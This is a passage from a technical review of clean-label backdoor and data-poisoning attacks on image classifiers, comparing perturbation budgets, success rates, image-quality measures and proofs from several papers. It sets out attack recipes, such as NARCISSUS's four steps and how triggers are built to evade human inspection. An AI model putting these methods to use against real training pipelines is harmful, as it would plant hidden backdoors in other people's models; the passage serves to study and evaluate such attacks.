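| Version, on CIFAR-10 | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| No discriminator (existence) | 8.97% | 4.14% | 1.90% |
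| No recogniser term (separability) | 42.9% | 11.4% | 2.87% |
| No labels (irrelevancy) | 98.9% | 93.1% | 85.3% |

Without the discriminator, G learns to fool Q with adversarial noise. That noise doesn't occur in real photographs, so relabelling photographs can't train the victim's model to respond to it. In the version without the recogniser term, the researchers chose the trigger by hand and relabelled the darkest images, which worked far less well.

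The last row shows why a success rate isn't enough to judge this attack. Without labels, the trigger still works most of the time, but G tends to turn every photograph into much the same pattern, and a trigger is much less useful if it makes the truck unrecognisable. Xu and colleagues tested this by training and testing classifiers on redrawn pictures with their correct labels. Accuracy was 91.2% with the full method, close to the 93.9% for ordinary photographs, but only 14.3% without labels.

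As with Invisible Poison, an adversarial effect is unlikely to explain the high success rates, because C-InfoGAN never learns which class is the target. The feature is also easy to learn. The success rate approached 100% after 4 passes through the training data, compared with 11 for an ordinary patch. G helps by giving test images a stronger version of the feature than the relabelled photographs have.

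The attacker doesn't need to see the whole dataset. When the attacker had access to 10% of the training images, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Anyone who looks at the images can still see that the labels are wrong. If the target class is "bird", 225 pictures of other things are mixed in with its 5,000 correct images. Xu and colleagues found that a tool for detecting label errors missed such images, because a model trained on the poisoned data gave their labels high confidence. Turner and colleagues' check used a classifier trained on separate clean images. That classifier would not have learned to associate the colour with the label, so it should still give the label "bird" a low probability for a picture of a truck.

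## How the perturbation budget changes success and visibility

Xu and colleagues' attack leaves every training photograph unaltered, then redraws the whole picture when the attacker uses the backdoor. Its perturbation budget is therefore zero for the training images and very large for the test images. Papers use "budget" for at least three quantities:

- the change that makes a training image harder to classify, or that steers the model's training
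- the strength of the trigger in the training images
- the strength of the trigger at test time

The main attack of Turner and colleagues applies its ℓ2 limit of 300 only to the change that makes images harder to classify. The trigger, a square in the corner, has full contrast in training and at test time. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) limits the change to each training image to 16/255 and leaves the trigger out of the training set, but puts a fully visible patch on the test images. Yu and colleagues hold the trigger to the same ℓ∞ limit in training and at test time.

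### Larger changes to the training images

Turner and colleagues kept the square patch fixed and varied only how much they altered the rest of the image. For the GAN attack, they tested values of τ from 0 to 0.3. With 300 poisoned images, the attack succeeded much more often than a plain patch only when τ was 0.2 or higher.

For the pixel perturbations they used the airplane class. The table gives the results with 75 poisoned images.

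| Budget | Success rate | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Near 0% | Ordinary photograph with a square |
| ℓ2 ≤ 300 or ℓ∞ ≤ 8 | Not above 70% | Little different from the original |
| ℓ2 ≤ 600 or ℓ∞ ≤ 16 | Above 70% | Apparent class rarely changes |
| ℓ2 ≤ 1,200 or ℓ∞ ≤ 32 | Above 70% | Obvious distortion; apparent class often changes |

The middle perturbation budgets seem to offer a better trade-off between success and visibility than the main attack's ℓ2 limit of 300, at least for an attacker who can place only 75 images.

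The sweep is better evidence of how the budgets rank than of how often an attacker should expect to succeed. Airplane was one of the hardest targets when Jin and colleagues retrained on the released images.

### One limit on the whole trigger

Yu and colleagues tested their clean-label attack at four ℓ∞ limits. Its trigger covers the whole image and is mostly an adversarial perturbation, with a pattern in the upper left corner that a small network can easily learn to recognise. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 by the share of the training set poisoned.

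| ℓ∞ limit | ResNet-18, 0.6% | ResNet-18, 1% | ResNet-18, 2% | VGG-16, 0.6% | VGG-16, 1% | VGG-16, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14% | 33% | 47% | 13% | 48% | 51% |
| 16/255 | 86% | 93% | 94% | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| 24/255 | 96% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 32/255 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The success rate rises steeply between 8/255 and 16/255 and levels off by 24/255. These rates include test images of the target class, so the rise is slightly steeper on the other nine classes, where the 14% in the first row corresponds to about 4%.

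In the steep range, a larger perturbation helps the attacker more than extra images do. On ResNet-18, going from 300 images to 1,000 at 8/255 raises the success rate from 14% to 47%, while doubling the limit to 16/255 with 300 images raises it from 14% to 86%. Accuracy on clean images stays between 90% and 93% in every case, so a victim who checks only accuracy would not notice either change.

The same pattern appears on other datasets, with some differences in where the curve flattens:

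| Dataset | Share poisoned | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8% | 14% | 92% | 99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.8% | 9% | 82% | 99% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1% | 16% | 63% | 90% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2% | 22% | 79% | 99% |

On CIFAR-100, a limit of 8/255 is too tight for this attack even when 0.8% of the training set is poisoned, which is 400 of the 500 images in the target class. Luo and colleagues' attack, which uses a different trigger for each image, also improved most between 10/255 and 15/255.

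Yu and colleagues then applied the same limits to seven older attacks. For those that normally use a small, fully visible patch, they let the trigger spread over the whole image and searched for a faint version that produces nearly the same internal features in a network as the patch. The results are therefore for adapted versions of the attacks. The table is for ResNet-18 with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

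| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 33% | 93% | 99% |
| Sleeper Agent | 29% | 70% | 99% |
| *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* | 26% | 75% | 99% |
| Invisible Poison | 24% | 73% | 98% |
| Reflection | 20% | 54% | 99% |
| Luo and colleagues | 18% | 70% | 95% |
| NARCISSUS | 16% | 50% | 92% |
| Turner and colleagues | 12% | 22% | 80% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, every attack fails more often than it works, and at 32/255 they all work most of the time. The attacks differ clearly only at 16/255, where the best and worst success rates are 71 points apart. A paper that compares attacks at 16/255 therefore shows the largest differences between them, while the same comparison at 32/255 would show hardly any.

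The 70% that Yu and colleagues give here for Sleeper Agent at 16/255 is uncertain, because their main comparison gives 61% for what appears to be the same test. They also give 61% for VGG-16, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

Souri and colleagues themselves report a success rate of 85.27% for Sleeper Agent on a ResNet-18, also with 500 poisoned images and changes of up to 16/255. Their test images carry a visible patch, whereas Yu and colleagues also limit how much the trigger can change test images. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but the two rates also measure slightly different things because Souri and colleagues count only test images from one source class.

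### When random noise is enough

The plateau at 32/255 is weak evidence that an attack is well designed. Yu and colleagues also used a fixed pattern of random noise as the trigger, and it succeeded only 12% of the time within 16/255 but 99% of the time within 32/255.

Two measurements help to explain the jump. The average loss of a clean ResNet-18 on images with the noise was 2.40 at 16/255 and 6.28 at 32/255. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a loss of 2.3, so the stronger noise makes the model confidently wrong. A two-layer network could also separate noisy images from clean ones almost perfectly at either strength. Strong noise therefore both hides the bird and gives the victim's model a simple cue that predicts "bird".

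Heavy noise weakened Turner and colleagues' attack on the dog class, but the trigger in that attack was a separate square. In Yu and colleagues' test, the noise was the trigger, so anything the model learned about the noise helped the attacker.

An ordinary adversarial perturbation, computed separately for each image, also succeeded more often with a looser limit, rising from 22% at 16/255 to about 80% at 32/255. At 16/255 it had by far the highest loss of the simple triggers (8.92), but it differed so much between images that the small network could not learn to recognise it. Under a tight limit, the attacker has to design a trigger that is both disruptive and easy to learn, while even random noise can be both when the limit is loose.

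### Faint triggers in training

A fully visible square can make an otherwise convincing poisoned image easy to spot, so Turner and colleagues tested their fainter square at several amplitudes. The amplitude is the amount they added to pixels that would have been white in the original square and subtracted from those that would have been black. An amplitude of 32 changes a grey pixel value of 120 to 152 or 88. An amplitude of 255 gives the original square.

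They tried amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64 on the dog class, with the ℓ2 limit on the rest of the image fixed at 300:

| Amplitude | ℓ2 size of a one-corner trigger | 75 poisoned images | 300 or more poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | Near 0% | Works |
| 32 | 166 | Near 0% | Works better |
| 64 | 333 | Near 0% | Works better still |

Turner and colleagues found that when an attacker poisoned 300 images, each doubling of the amplitude from 16 to 64 added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, but going from 64 to 255 added almost nothing. An attacker therefore has little reason to use full contrast with 300 poisoned images, but does have a reason to use it with only 75. At an amplitude of 32, the attack worked on all ten classes with at least 300 poisoned images.

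Souri and colleagues write that this attack fails when the patch is transparent enough to go unnoticed. That claim is too broad, because the tests on the dog class support it for 75 images but not for 300.

The sizes in the table also show how much of a poisoned image's total change comes from the square trigger. If the trigger and the perturbation are unrelated, their ℓ2 sizes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. A perturbation of 300 and a trigger of 83 give a total of about 311, compared with about 725 for the full-contrast trigger. Making the trigger fainter therefore brings the finished image much closer to its nominal budget.

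### Stronger triggers at test time

An attacker can poison the training set with a faint trigger and then use a full-contrast one at test time. People may inspect the training images, but they may never see an image that a camera passes straight to a classifier. Turner and colleagues trained models on four-corner triggers with an amplitude of 16, then tested them with both the faint trigger and the full-contrast one. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-contrast trigger succeeded essentially 100%.

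In the earlier toy model, a trigger with a score of 3 gave a frog photograph a 12% probability of being classified as "bird". If doubling the trigger's strength raises its score to 6, that probability rises to 73%. A real network may not respond in proportion to the trigger's strength.

A report that gives only the limit on the training images can make an attack look stealthier than it is. In NARCISSUS, for example, the attacker magnifies the trigger at test time. In Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 92% of the time in its usual form and 50% when both the training and test triggers had to stay within 16/255. Under the same restriction, the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack fell from 96% to 23%. The lower figures are the relevant ones only if someone looks at the images that reach the finished model.

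### Smaller changes with wrong labels

The position of the steep range also depends on the labels. In *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) relabel the poisoned images and use a trigger that may change only a certain number of pixels, each only slightly. The attacker starts with an empty trigger and a classifier trained on clean data. Every few steps, the method picks the pixels whose values most affect how strongly the classifier favours the target class. It then takes a projected gradient step like those in the ℓ∞ attack and resets the trigger to zero at all other pixels. The finished trigger is the same for every image.

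One study compared three triggers with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Each trigger changed 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels by at most 8/255. The study repeated the test on photographs of 20 people's faces, changing 1,600 of 16,384 pixels within the same limit. The victim trained a ResNet-18 in both tests.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.87% | 1.74% |
| Calculated values at random positions | 88.49% | 27.79% |
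| Calculated values and positions | 97.60% | 96.21% |

All three triggers have the same perturbation limits but differ in success, so the norm is a poor predictor of success even within one experiment. Choosing which pixels to change matters much more on the larger images, where a random tenth of the pixels often misses the areas the model relies on.

Gao and colleagues varied the limit from 4/255 to 20/255. On CIFAR-10, their full method exceeded 90% success at 4/255, while the two simpler triggers needed limits three or four times as large to do about as well. Changing more pixels also raised success. The full method exceeded 90% with 50 changed pixels, compared with about 150 for calculated values at random positions and 200 for random noise.

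Most of this advantage disappears when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Gao and colleagues doubled both limits, to 200 changed pixels and a change of 16/255 per pixel, but the attack succeeded only 62.35% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. Poisoning 5% of the training set, which is half of the target class, raised the success rate to 91.73%. The relabelled version had a higher success rate with half as many changed pixels, half the change per pixel and a fifth as many poisoned images.

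The attacker computes this trigger to fool a clean classifier, and Gao and colleagues do not report its success rate on an unpoisoned model in their main results. Some of the 97.60% success rate could therefore come from the trigger's adversarial effect rather than the poisoning, as in the attack of Luo and colleagues.

### Sweeps that are hard to compare

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind ISSBA, also relabel their images in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*. They adjust random noise so that it strongly activates one chosen neuron near the end of a trained network, while a penalty keeps the noise small. They then retrain the network on images with this noise added.

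On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, success exceeded 90% at every ℓ2 norm tested, so it had already levelled off at the smallest norm. On the GTSRB traffic signs, success exceeded 80% only when the norm was above 9. But with another network and 10% of the data poisoned, a trigger with a norm of 1 succeeded 91.92% of the time on the same traffic signs. The budget an attack needs therefore depends on more than the dataset.

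These norms cannot be compared directly with those of Turner and colleagues because the pixel scale used to calculate them is unclear. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a norm of 10 is an average change of about 0.18 levels, which rounding would mostly erase. If they run from 0 to 1, it is about 46 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, which would be easy to see. The ℓ∞ results have a worse problem because the reported values conflict: Li and colleagues give a range of 0.11 to 0.15 when they describe the method, later say that the search gets stuck below 0.6, and then report triggers with a norm of 0.1.

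Their other attack, which hides text in the lowest bits of the pixel values of relabelled images, gives a clearer result. Each character takes 8 bits, so 200 characters fill about half of the 3,072 lowest bits in a CIFAR-10 picture, while 600 fill all of them and some of the next-lowest bits. The model needed 300 passes through the data to learn the 200-character text but only 11 to learn the 600-character text.

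A small budget can therefore delay a backdoor without preventing it. A model trained for only 100 passes might never learn a trigger that it would pick up with longer training. This could be one reason the lowest-bit attack did so badly on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Norms measure how much the pixel values change, which isn't the same as how different the picture looks. Papers often also report one or more of three image-quality measures.

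The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares the largest possible pixel value with the root-mean-square change r:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / r)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. An ℓ2 change of 300 to a CIFAR-10 image has a root-mean-square change r of about 5.4 and a PSNR of about 33.5 decibels. Doubling the change lowers the PSNR by about 6 decibels. For images of one size, PSNR is the ℓ2 norm on another scale, so it is no better a measure of visibility.

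The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small regions of the two pictures and averages the results. Li and colleagues define it as a product of three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure. With the usual weights it simplifies to

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average pixel values of the two regions, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance, which is high when the regions get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂, about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by zero. Identical regions score 1.

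Suppose a region has an average value of 100 and the attacker moves every value by exactly 8. The ℓ∞ norm is 8 and the PSNR is 30.1 decibels whatever the direction of each move, but the SSIM varies a great deal:

| Region | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth sky (standard deviation 5) | Every value rises by 8 | 0.997 |
| Smooth sky (standard deviation 5) | Each value rises or falls by 8 at random | 0.63 |
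| Rough grass (standard deviation 50) | Each value rises or falls by 8 at random | 0.99 |

Perturbations with equal norms can differ in how visible they are. A sky made evenly brighter still looks like sky, but random noise of the same norm makes it look grainy. Rough grass hides that noise, so an attacker with a fixed ε would benefit from choosing images with plenty of texture.

The third measure, LPIPS, runs both pictures through a network trained to classify photographs. It rescales the features at several layers, squares the difference between the two pictures' features at each position, and combines the results with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical pictures score 0.

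### Where the measures disagree

Gao and colleagues report these figures for CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 1% of the data relabelled. The largest changes are measured on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Trigger | Pixels changed | Largest change | SSIM | LPIPS | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patch | 9 | 207 | 0.974 | Below 0.001 | 100% |
| Blend | 1,020 | 48 | 0.774 | 0.028 | 98.16% |
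| One adversarial pattern for all images | 1,020 | 8 | 0.919 | 0.001 | 85.47% |
| ISSBA | 1,024 | 13 | 0.989 | Below 0.001 | 0.76% |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse trigger | 100 | 8 | 0.993 | Below 0.001 | 97.60% |

The patch has a smaller effect on SSIM than the faint adversarial pattern does, although a person would spot the patch first. SSIM averages over the whole picture, and the patch covers only 9 of its 1,024 pixels, so a glaring change in one corner barely affects the score. The ℓ∞ norm is high for the patch because it measures the largest change to any pixel, but it doesn't reflect how many pixels change.

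On the larger face pictures, SSIM and LPIPS rank these two triggers in opposite order. The patch scores better on SSIM, at 0.965 against 0.870, but worse on LPIPS, at 0.08 against 0.05. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict on traffic signs, where their ℓ∞ trigger was slightly more noticeable than an older, conspicuous trigger by an SSIM-based score but less noticeable by LPIPS. The attack that appears stealthier can therefore depend on which measure a paper reports.

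Luo and colleagues' attack and ISSBA both train their generators to keep LPIPS low, so a good score partly shows that the training worked. It is also weaker evidence about what a person would see than the same score would be for an attack not trained on LPIPS.

The ISSBA row also shows why visibility and success should be read together. Its images score well, but the attack almost never worked here with 1% of the data poisoned. The original paper's main tests poisoned 10%.

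### What people notice

Asking people avoids some of these problems. *Meta-Sift* (2022), a paper on finding clean images in a poisoned dataset, reports a study in which 48 annotators inspected images and missed over 86% of the poisoned ones whose features had changed but whose labels had not. This strongly supports the idea that correct labels help poisoned images escape notice. It does not show that the annotators missed them because the perturbations had a small norm, since an image can change a great deal and still fit its label, as Turner and colleagues' GAN images do.

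Gao and colleagues showed 20 people five sets of five images, with one poisoned image in each set, and asked which image had been modified. The participants were right 23% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only 100 answers in total, the true rate could easily be 15% or 30%. The InvLBA study, which found a chance-level result, asked participants to make the same kind of choice but used many more groups of images.

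Gao and colleagues ran their survey on only one version of the trigger, so it cannot show how strong the trigger must be before people begin to notice it. Turner and colleagues came closest to testing visibility across a range of strengths when they inspected their own images at three sizes in each norm. A better test would show independent viewers the same photographs at 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, since Yu and colleagues' attack goes from mostly failing to almost always working within that range.

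## Why some attacks reach nearly 100 per cent, and how far the figure holds

In a backdoor attack, a success rate near 100 per cent means that the trigger almost always overrides the rest of the picture. Relabelling the poisoned images makes this easy, because the model then has to learn a strong response to the trigger. Attackers who keep the labels correct have reached similar rates by making the trigger stronger at test time or by using a trigger that also hides what the picture shows.

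### Eight attacks under one limit

Yu and colleagues ran eight clean-label attacks against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with 1% of the training set (500 images) poisoned. They tested each attack with its own settings, then with every change to an image limited to 16/255, both in training and at test time.

| Attack | Own settings | Within 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible Poison | 98% | 73% |
| Turner and colleagues | 96% | 23% |
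| *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* | 95% | 75% |
| Yu and colleagues | 93% | 93% |
| NARCISSUS | 92% | 50% |
| Reflection | 90% | 54% |
| Sleeper Agent | 71% | 61% |
| Luo and colleagues | 70% | 70% |

Six of the eight attacks succeed at least 90% of the time with their own settings, but only one does under the common limit, and it was developed by the people who ran the comparison. They also required every attack to use networks of similar size, usually a small nine-layer surrogate on CIFAR-10. This keeps the computation equal but may lower the success rates of attacks that work better with a larger network.

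Yu and colleagues got the 23% for Turner and colleagues' attack after replacing its original square with a faint pattern, and a different pattern might have succeeded more often.

Luo and colleagues' image-specific attack stays at 70%, presumably because Yu and colleagues also used 16/255 as the attack's own setting. The attack did much better at 32/255, and at 30/255 in Luo and colleagues' own test, so the unchanged 70% doesn't show that it copes well with a tight limit.

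The gaps between attacks are wider on a harder dataset. On 100 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, with 0.8% of the data poisoned and the same limit of 16/255, Yu and colleagues' attack succeeded 82% of the time. The rate was 44% for *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, 27% for Invisible Poison and 11% for Reflection. Luo and colleagues' attack succeeded 8% of the time, Turner and colleagues' attack and Sleeper Agent 4% each, and NARCISSUS 2%. An attack that does nothing would succeed about 1% of the time.

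### A model can learn a trigger that still loses

A low success rate might mean that the model never learned the trigger. To check, Yu and colleagues gave their poisoned models the triggers without the photographs, either alone or on a plain grey background. The table gives the share of these inputs that a ResNet-18 assigned to the target class when the limit was 8/255.

| Input | 300 poisoned images | 500 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images |
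|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| Trigger on plain grey | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Trigger on test photographs | 14% | 33% | 47% |

The model seems to have learned the trigger well, but the photograph's own features seem to outweigh it, as in the earlier toy model trained on blurred birds. At 16/255 the trigger is strong enough to outweigh them most of the time. The attack's success rate is then 86% to 94% on photographs and at least 99% on the trigger alone.

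The test needs a control that Yu and colleagues don't report: how often an unpoisoned model labels a plain grey square as the target class. Their target was class 0, "airplane" in CIFAR-10, and many airplane pictures are mostly plain sky, so an unpoisoned model might also call the square an airplane. The rise from 80% to 98% with more poison suggests that the model did learn something from it, but the initial 80% could be partly due to the choice of class.

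### Turning the trigger up

If the model has learned the trigger but the rest of the image has more influence on its prediction, a stronger trigger should work without more poisoned training images. That would explain why success rates above 20% with the faint trigger of Turner and colleagues rose to essentially 100% with the full-contrast one. Backdoors with success rates of 25% and 90% on the faint trigger can therefore be equally useful to an attacker who can use a visible pattern later.

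This jump can hardly be an adversarial effect, since the black-and-white pattern was chosen by hand and has nothing to do with the target class. Full contrast didn't reliably help where the faint trigger had barely worked.

Yang and colleagues found the same with their checkerboard. The success rate was 37.47% with twenty CIFAR-10 images poisoned at 4/255, and it rose to 95.92% when the test trigger was 10/255. With a single poisoned image, the rate was 74.41% at 10/255 and 95.87% at 15/255. The earlier test on clean models shows that the poison accounts for nearly all the success at 10/255.

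### How NARCISSUS works

NARCISSUS, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, includes this step by design. It also computes a trigger that already looks like the target class to a classifier, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Turner and colleagues instead use an arbitrary square as the trigger and make the rest of the image harder to learn.

The attacker needs some images of the target class and a public collection of other pictures. For CIFAR-10 the public pictures came from Tiny-ImageNet, and for the face dataset PubFig from CelebA. The attack has four steps:

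1. Train a surrogate on the public pictures, then train it briefly on the target-class images so that it learns to recognise them.
2. Find one pattern δ that makes the surrogate more confident about all the target-class images at once.
3. Add δ to a few target-class images and hand them over with their correct labels.
4. At test time, multiply δ by about three and add it to any photograph.

The second step solves

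δ* = arg min over δ of Σ L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

where f is the surrogate, t the target class, and the sum runs over target-class images. Turner and colleagues search for changes that raise the loss on such images, and this search lowers it. Zeng and colleagues describe δ as pointing towards the inside of the class. That direction depends mostly on the class's own images and less on where its boundaries with other classes lie, which would explain why the attacker can do without the other classes.

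| Dataset | Poisoned images | NARCISSUS | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 97.36% | 3.21% |
| PubFig | 3 | 99.89% | 0.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 85.81% | 1.72% |

The victim models were trained with random crops and with flips or rotations, so these rates already account for mild augmentation. The surrogate's architecture need not match the victim's either. Across nine pairings of three architectures on CIFAR-10, the lowest success rate was 82.05%, and three pairings reached 100%. The CIFAR-10 rate fell to 85.88% without the brief training on the target class, and to 83.80% when that training ran for fifteen rounds instead of five. With the perturbation limit cut to 2/255, the attack still succeeded about 31% of the time.

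The fourth step triples the strength of the trigger, from 16/255 to 48/255. Zeng and colleagues justify this by saying that test inputs get less scrutiny than training images, because they often arrive online and need an immediate answer. They add that the older attacks in their comparison make even larger changes at test time, up to a full-contrast patch. Both points are fair, but the 16/255 budget quoted for NARCISSUS applies only to the training images, and the 97.36% success rate was measured with the 48/255 trigger.

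A trigger computed to look like the target class could also fool a model trained without poison. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which would rule this out if they measured it with the magnified trigger. They don't say whether they did, and ordinary mistakes would produce about the same rate. The clean model misclassifies 4.41% of test images, or 0.49% for each of the nine wrong classes if the errors are spread evenly. The Tiny-ImageNet figure, 0.13%, is also close to the rate expected from ordinary mistakes.

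Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence, having measured a success rate of only 13.06% when they put this trigger on easy images. Its adversarial effect can hardly have been larger than that, so most of the much higher success rate with hard images came from the poisoning. There is no such check for the 99.89% success rate on PubFig, where a test on a clean model would matter most because only three faces were poisoned.

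Zeng and colleagues' 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet is also hard to reconcile with the 2% that Yu and colleagues measured with many more poisoned images. The missing magnification must account for part of the gap, but the two groups also used different surrogates, victims and numbers of classes, so it isn't possible to say how much.

### Three conditions for a trigger that works on other classes

In a clean-label attack, the victim's model learns that a bird with the trigger is a "bird". No training image shows a frog with the trigger, so the training loss doesn't force the model to call such a frog a "bird". Yu and colleagues proved that the model will do so if the trigger meets three conditions. In these conditions, P(x) is the trigger on image x, G is a model trained on clean data, F is the victim's model, and G_t and F_t are the probabilities they give the target class t.

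The first is that the trigger hides the target class from a clean model. On target-class images,

E[ G_t(x + P(x)) ] ≤ ε

If a clean model gives birds with the trigger an average 5% probability of being birds, ε is 0.05.

The second is that triggers look alike across classes. Any kind of pattern can appear at most λ times as often in the other classes' triggers as in the target class's. Using the same trigger on every image gives λ = 1, the best value. If the target class is birds, and a texture appears in 2% of bird triggers and 6% of the other classes' triggers, λ is at least 3.

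The third is that the backdoor responds to the trigger in the same way with or without a picture underneath:

E[ | (F − G)_t(P(x)) − (F − G)_t(x + P(x)) | ] ≤ τ

Here (F − G)_t is how much more probability the victim's model assigns to the target class than the clean model does, so it measures only the poison's effect.

The proof extends the poison's effect from birds to frogs by considering the trigger alone. Suppose the victim's model gives bird images with the trigger a 98% probability of "bird", and a clean model gives them 5%. The poison has then added 93 points. By the third condition, it also adds about 93 points for the trigger alone. By the second condition, the same is true of the triggers made for frogs. By the third condition again, the poison adds about 93 points when those triggers are placed on frog images. A clean model can't give a frog image less than a 0% probability of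 "bird", so the victim's model must give a frog image with the trigger at least about 93%.

The first condition is another form of Turner and colleagues' hard-to-learn principle. If a clean model had recognised the triggered birds 90% of the time, the poison would have added only 8 percentage points, and the argument would guarantee almost nothing for frogs.

An attacker can't easily aim for the third condition, so Yu and colleagues instead require the trigger to be a shortcut, which is simpler to build. In their definition, a shortcut lets a linear rule (a weighted sum of pixel values with a cut-off) separate two sets of images that no such rule could separate before.

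### Building the combined trigger

Their attack combines a hiding part and a shortcut part in one trigger. The attacker first trains a small network on half of the training images, using adversarial training. For each image, projected gradient descent then changes everything except the upper left corner to raise that network's loss.

The attacker trains a second network, with only two layers, to tell these altered images from clean ones. During training, the attacker also adjusts the corner of each altered image to lower this network's loss, which makes the corner patterns very easy to recognise and similar from image to image. On one graphics card, the first network took 400 minutes to train for CIFAR-10 and the second took 30. Making triggers for 100 images then took 2 minutes.

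Turner and colleagues' attack also pairs a hiding change with an easy pattern, but it uses the hiding change only in training. At test time the square has to outweigh the features of a clear photograph. In Yu and colleagues' attack the hiding change is part of the trigger, so it also obscures the frog in the test image and leaves fewer clear features for the corner pattern to outweigh. This is probably the main reason why Yu and colleagues' attack keeps its 93% under the common limit while Turner and colleagues' attack falls to 23%.

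Hiding the frog doesn't by itself make a model label the image "bird". Neither network uses the target class, so an unpoisoned model would score only about 10% averaged over all ten possible targets, as with Invisible Poison. Yu and colleagues found similar success for all ten targets, so most of the 93% must come from the poison.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem gives an upper limit on how often the trigger fails. In the detailed version, with λ, ε, τ as above, the failure rate is with high probability at most

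2λ [ 2R/s + 4C/s + √(ln(2/q) / (Ns)) + τ/η + ε ] + 2τ + 2(λ − 1)η

R is the victim's average training loss, s the share of the whole training set that carries the trigger, η the share that belongs to the target class, and N the number of training images. C measures how well networks of that size can fit random labels, and q is roughly the chance that the guarantee doesn't hold.

The formula shows what helps an attacker: more poison, a victim that fits its training data closely, and small values of ε and τ. It can't be used to predict a success rate. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, s is 0.01, so a training loss of only 0.001 adds 0.4 to the limit. The square root adds about 0.17 at q = 0.05. A network large enough to memorise random labels has a C near 0.5, which makes the C term alone 400, although a failure rate can't exceed 1. Yu and colleagues argue that C shrinks towards zero as the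 training set grows. This is true for a fixed network with bounded parameters, but we can infer little from it about C at 50,000 images.

Even the terms researchers can measure make the theorem's bound loose. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* uses the same theorem and measures ε as 0.38 on its ImageNet sample. That adds at least 0.76 to the limit on the failure rate, so the highest success rate the theorem could guarantee was 24%, compared with a measured rate of 72.44%.

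The formula assumes that the attacker picks the poisoned images at random from the target class and uses the same trigger function in training and at test time, which rules out a magnified trigger. The third condition depends on the victim's finished model, so nobody can check it in advance. Getting from "shortcut" to the third condition also requires assuming that the difference between the two models responds to simple added features in a regular way. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear functions and for steadily increasing functions of them, but assume it for deep networks, citing earlier experiments in which networks learned such shortcuts.

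A companion theorem limits the error on clean images to (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times the training error, plus terms that shrink with more data, where α is the poisoned share of the target class. The factor is about 4.2 when α is 10% and 12 when it is 80%. The actual damage was much milder than these factors suggest. With 4,000 of the 5,000 target-class images poisoned at 16/255, accuracy was still 89% overall and 88% on the target class.

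### Testing the conditions

Yu and colleagues compared five kinds of trigger, again with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a ResNet-18 as the victim. They used a clean model's loss on triggered images as a stand-in for the first condition, where higher means better hidden. For the third, they measured how badly a two-layer network separates triggered images from clean ones. Guessing would score about 1.39, and a lower score is better for the attacker.

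| Trigger | Clean model's loss, 16/255 | Separation loss, 16/255 | Success, 16/255 | Success, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random noise | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 99% |
| Adversarial noise, separate for each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut noise | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 93% |
| One adversarial pattern for all images | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 92% |
| Combined trigger | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 99% |

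At 16/255, adversarial noise hides the picture very well but gives the model nothing consistent to learn, while shortcut noise is very easy to learn but leaves the picture recognisable. Each fails most of the time on its own, but the two combined succeed 93% of the time. A single adversarial pattern applied to all images does better than either type alone because it partly hides the picture and also gives the model something fairly consistent to learn. With a VGG-16, random noise again had the lowest success rate, at 16%, and the combination had the highest, at 91%.

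At 32/255 the differences nearly vanish, and even random noise reaches 99%. Adversarial noise reaches 80% although its patterns still vary widely between images. Yu and colleagues therefore conclude that a trigger can make up for low similarity by scoring well on the other two measures.

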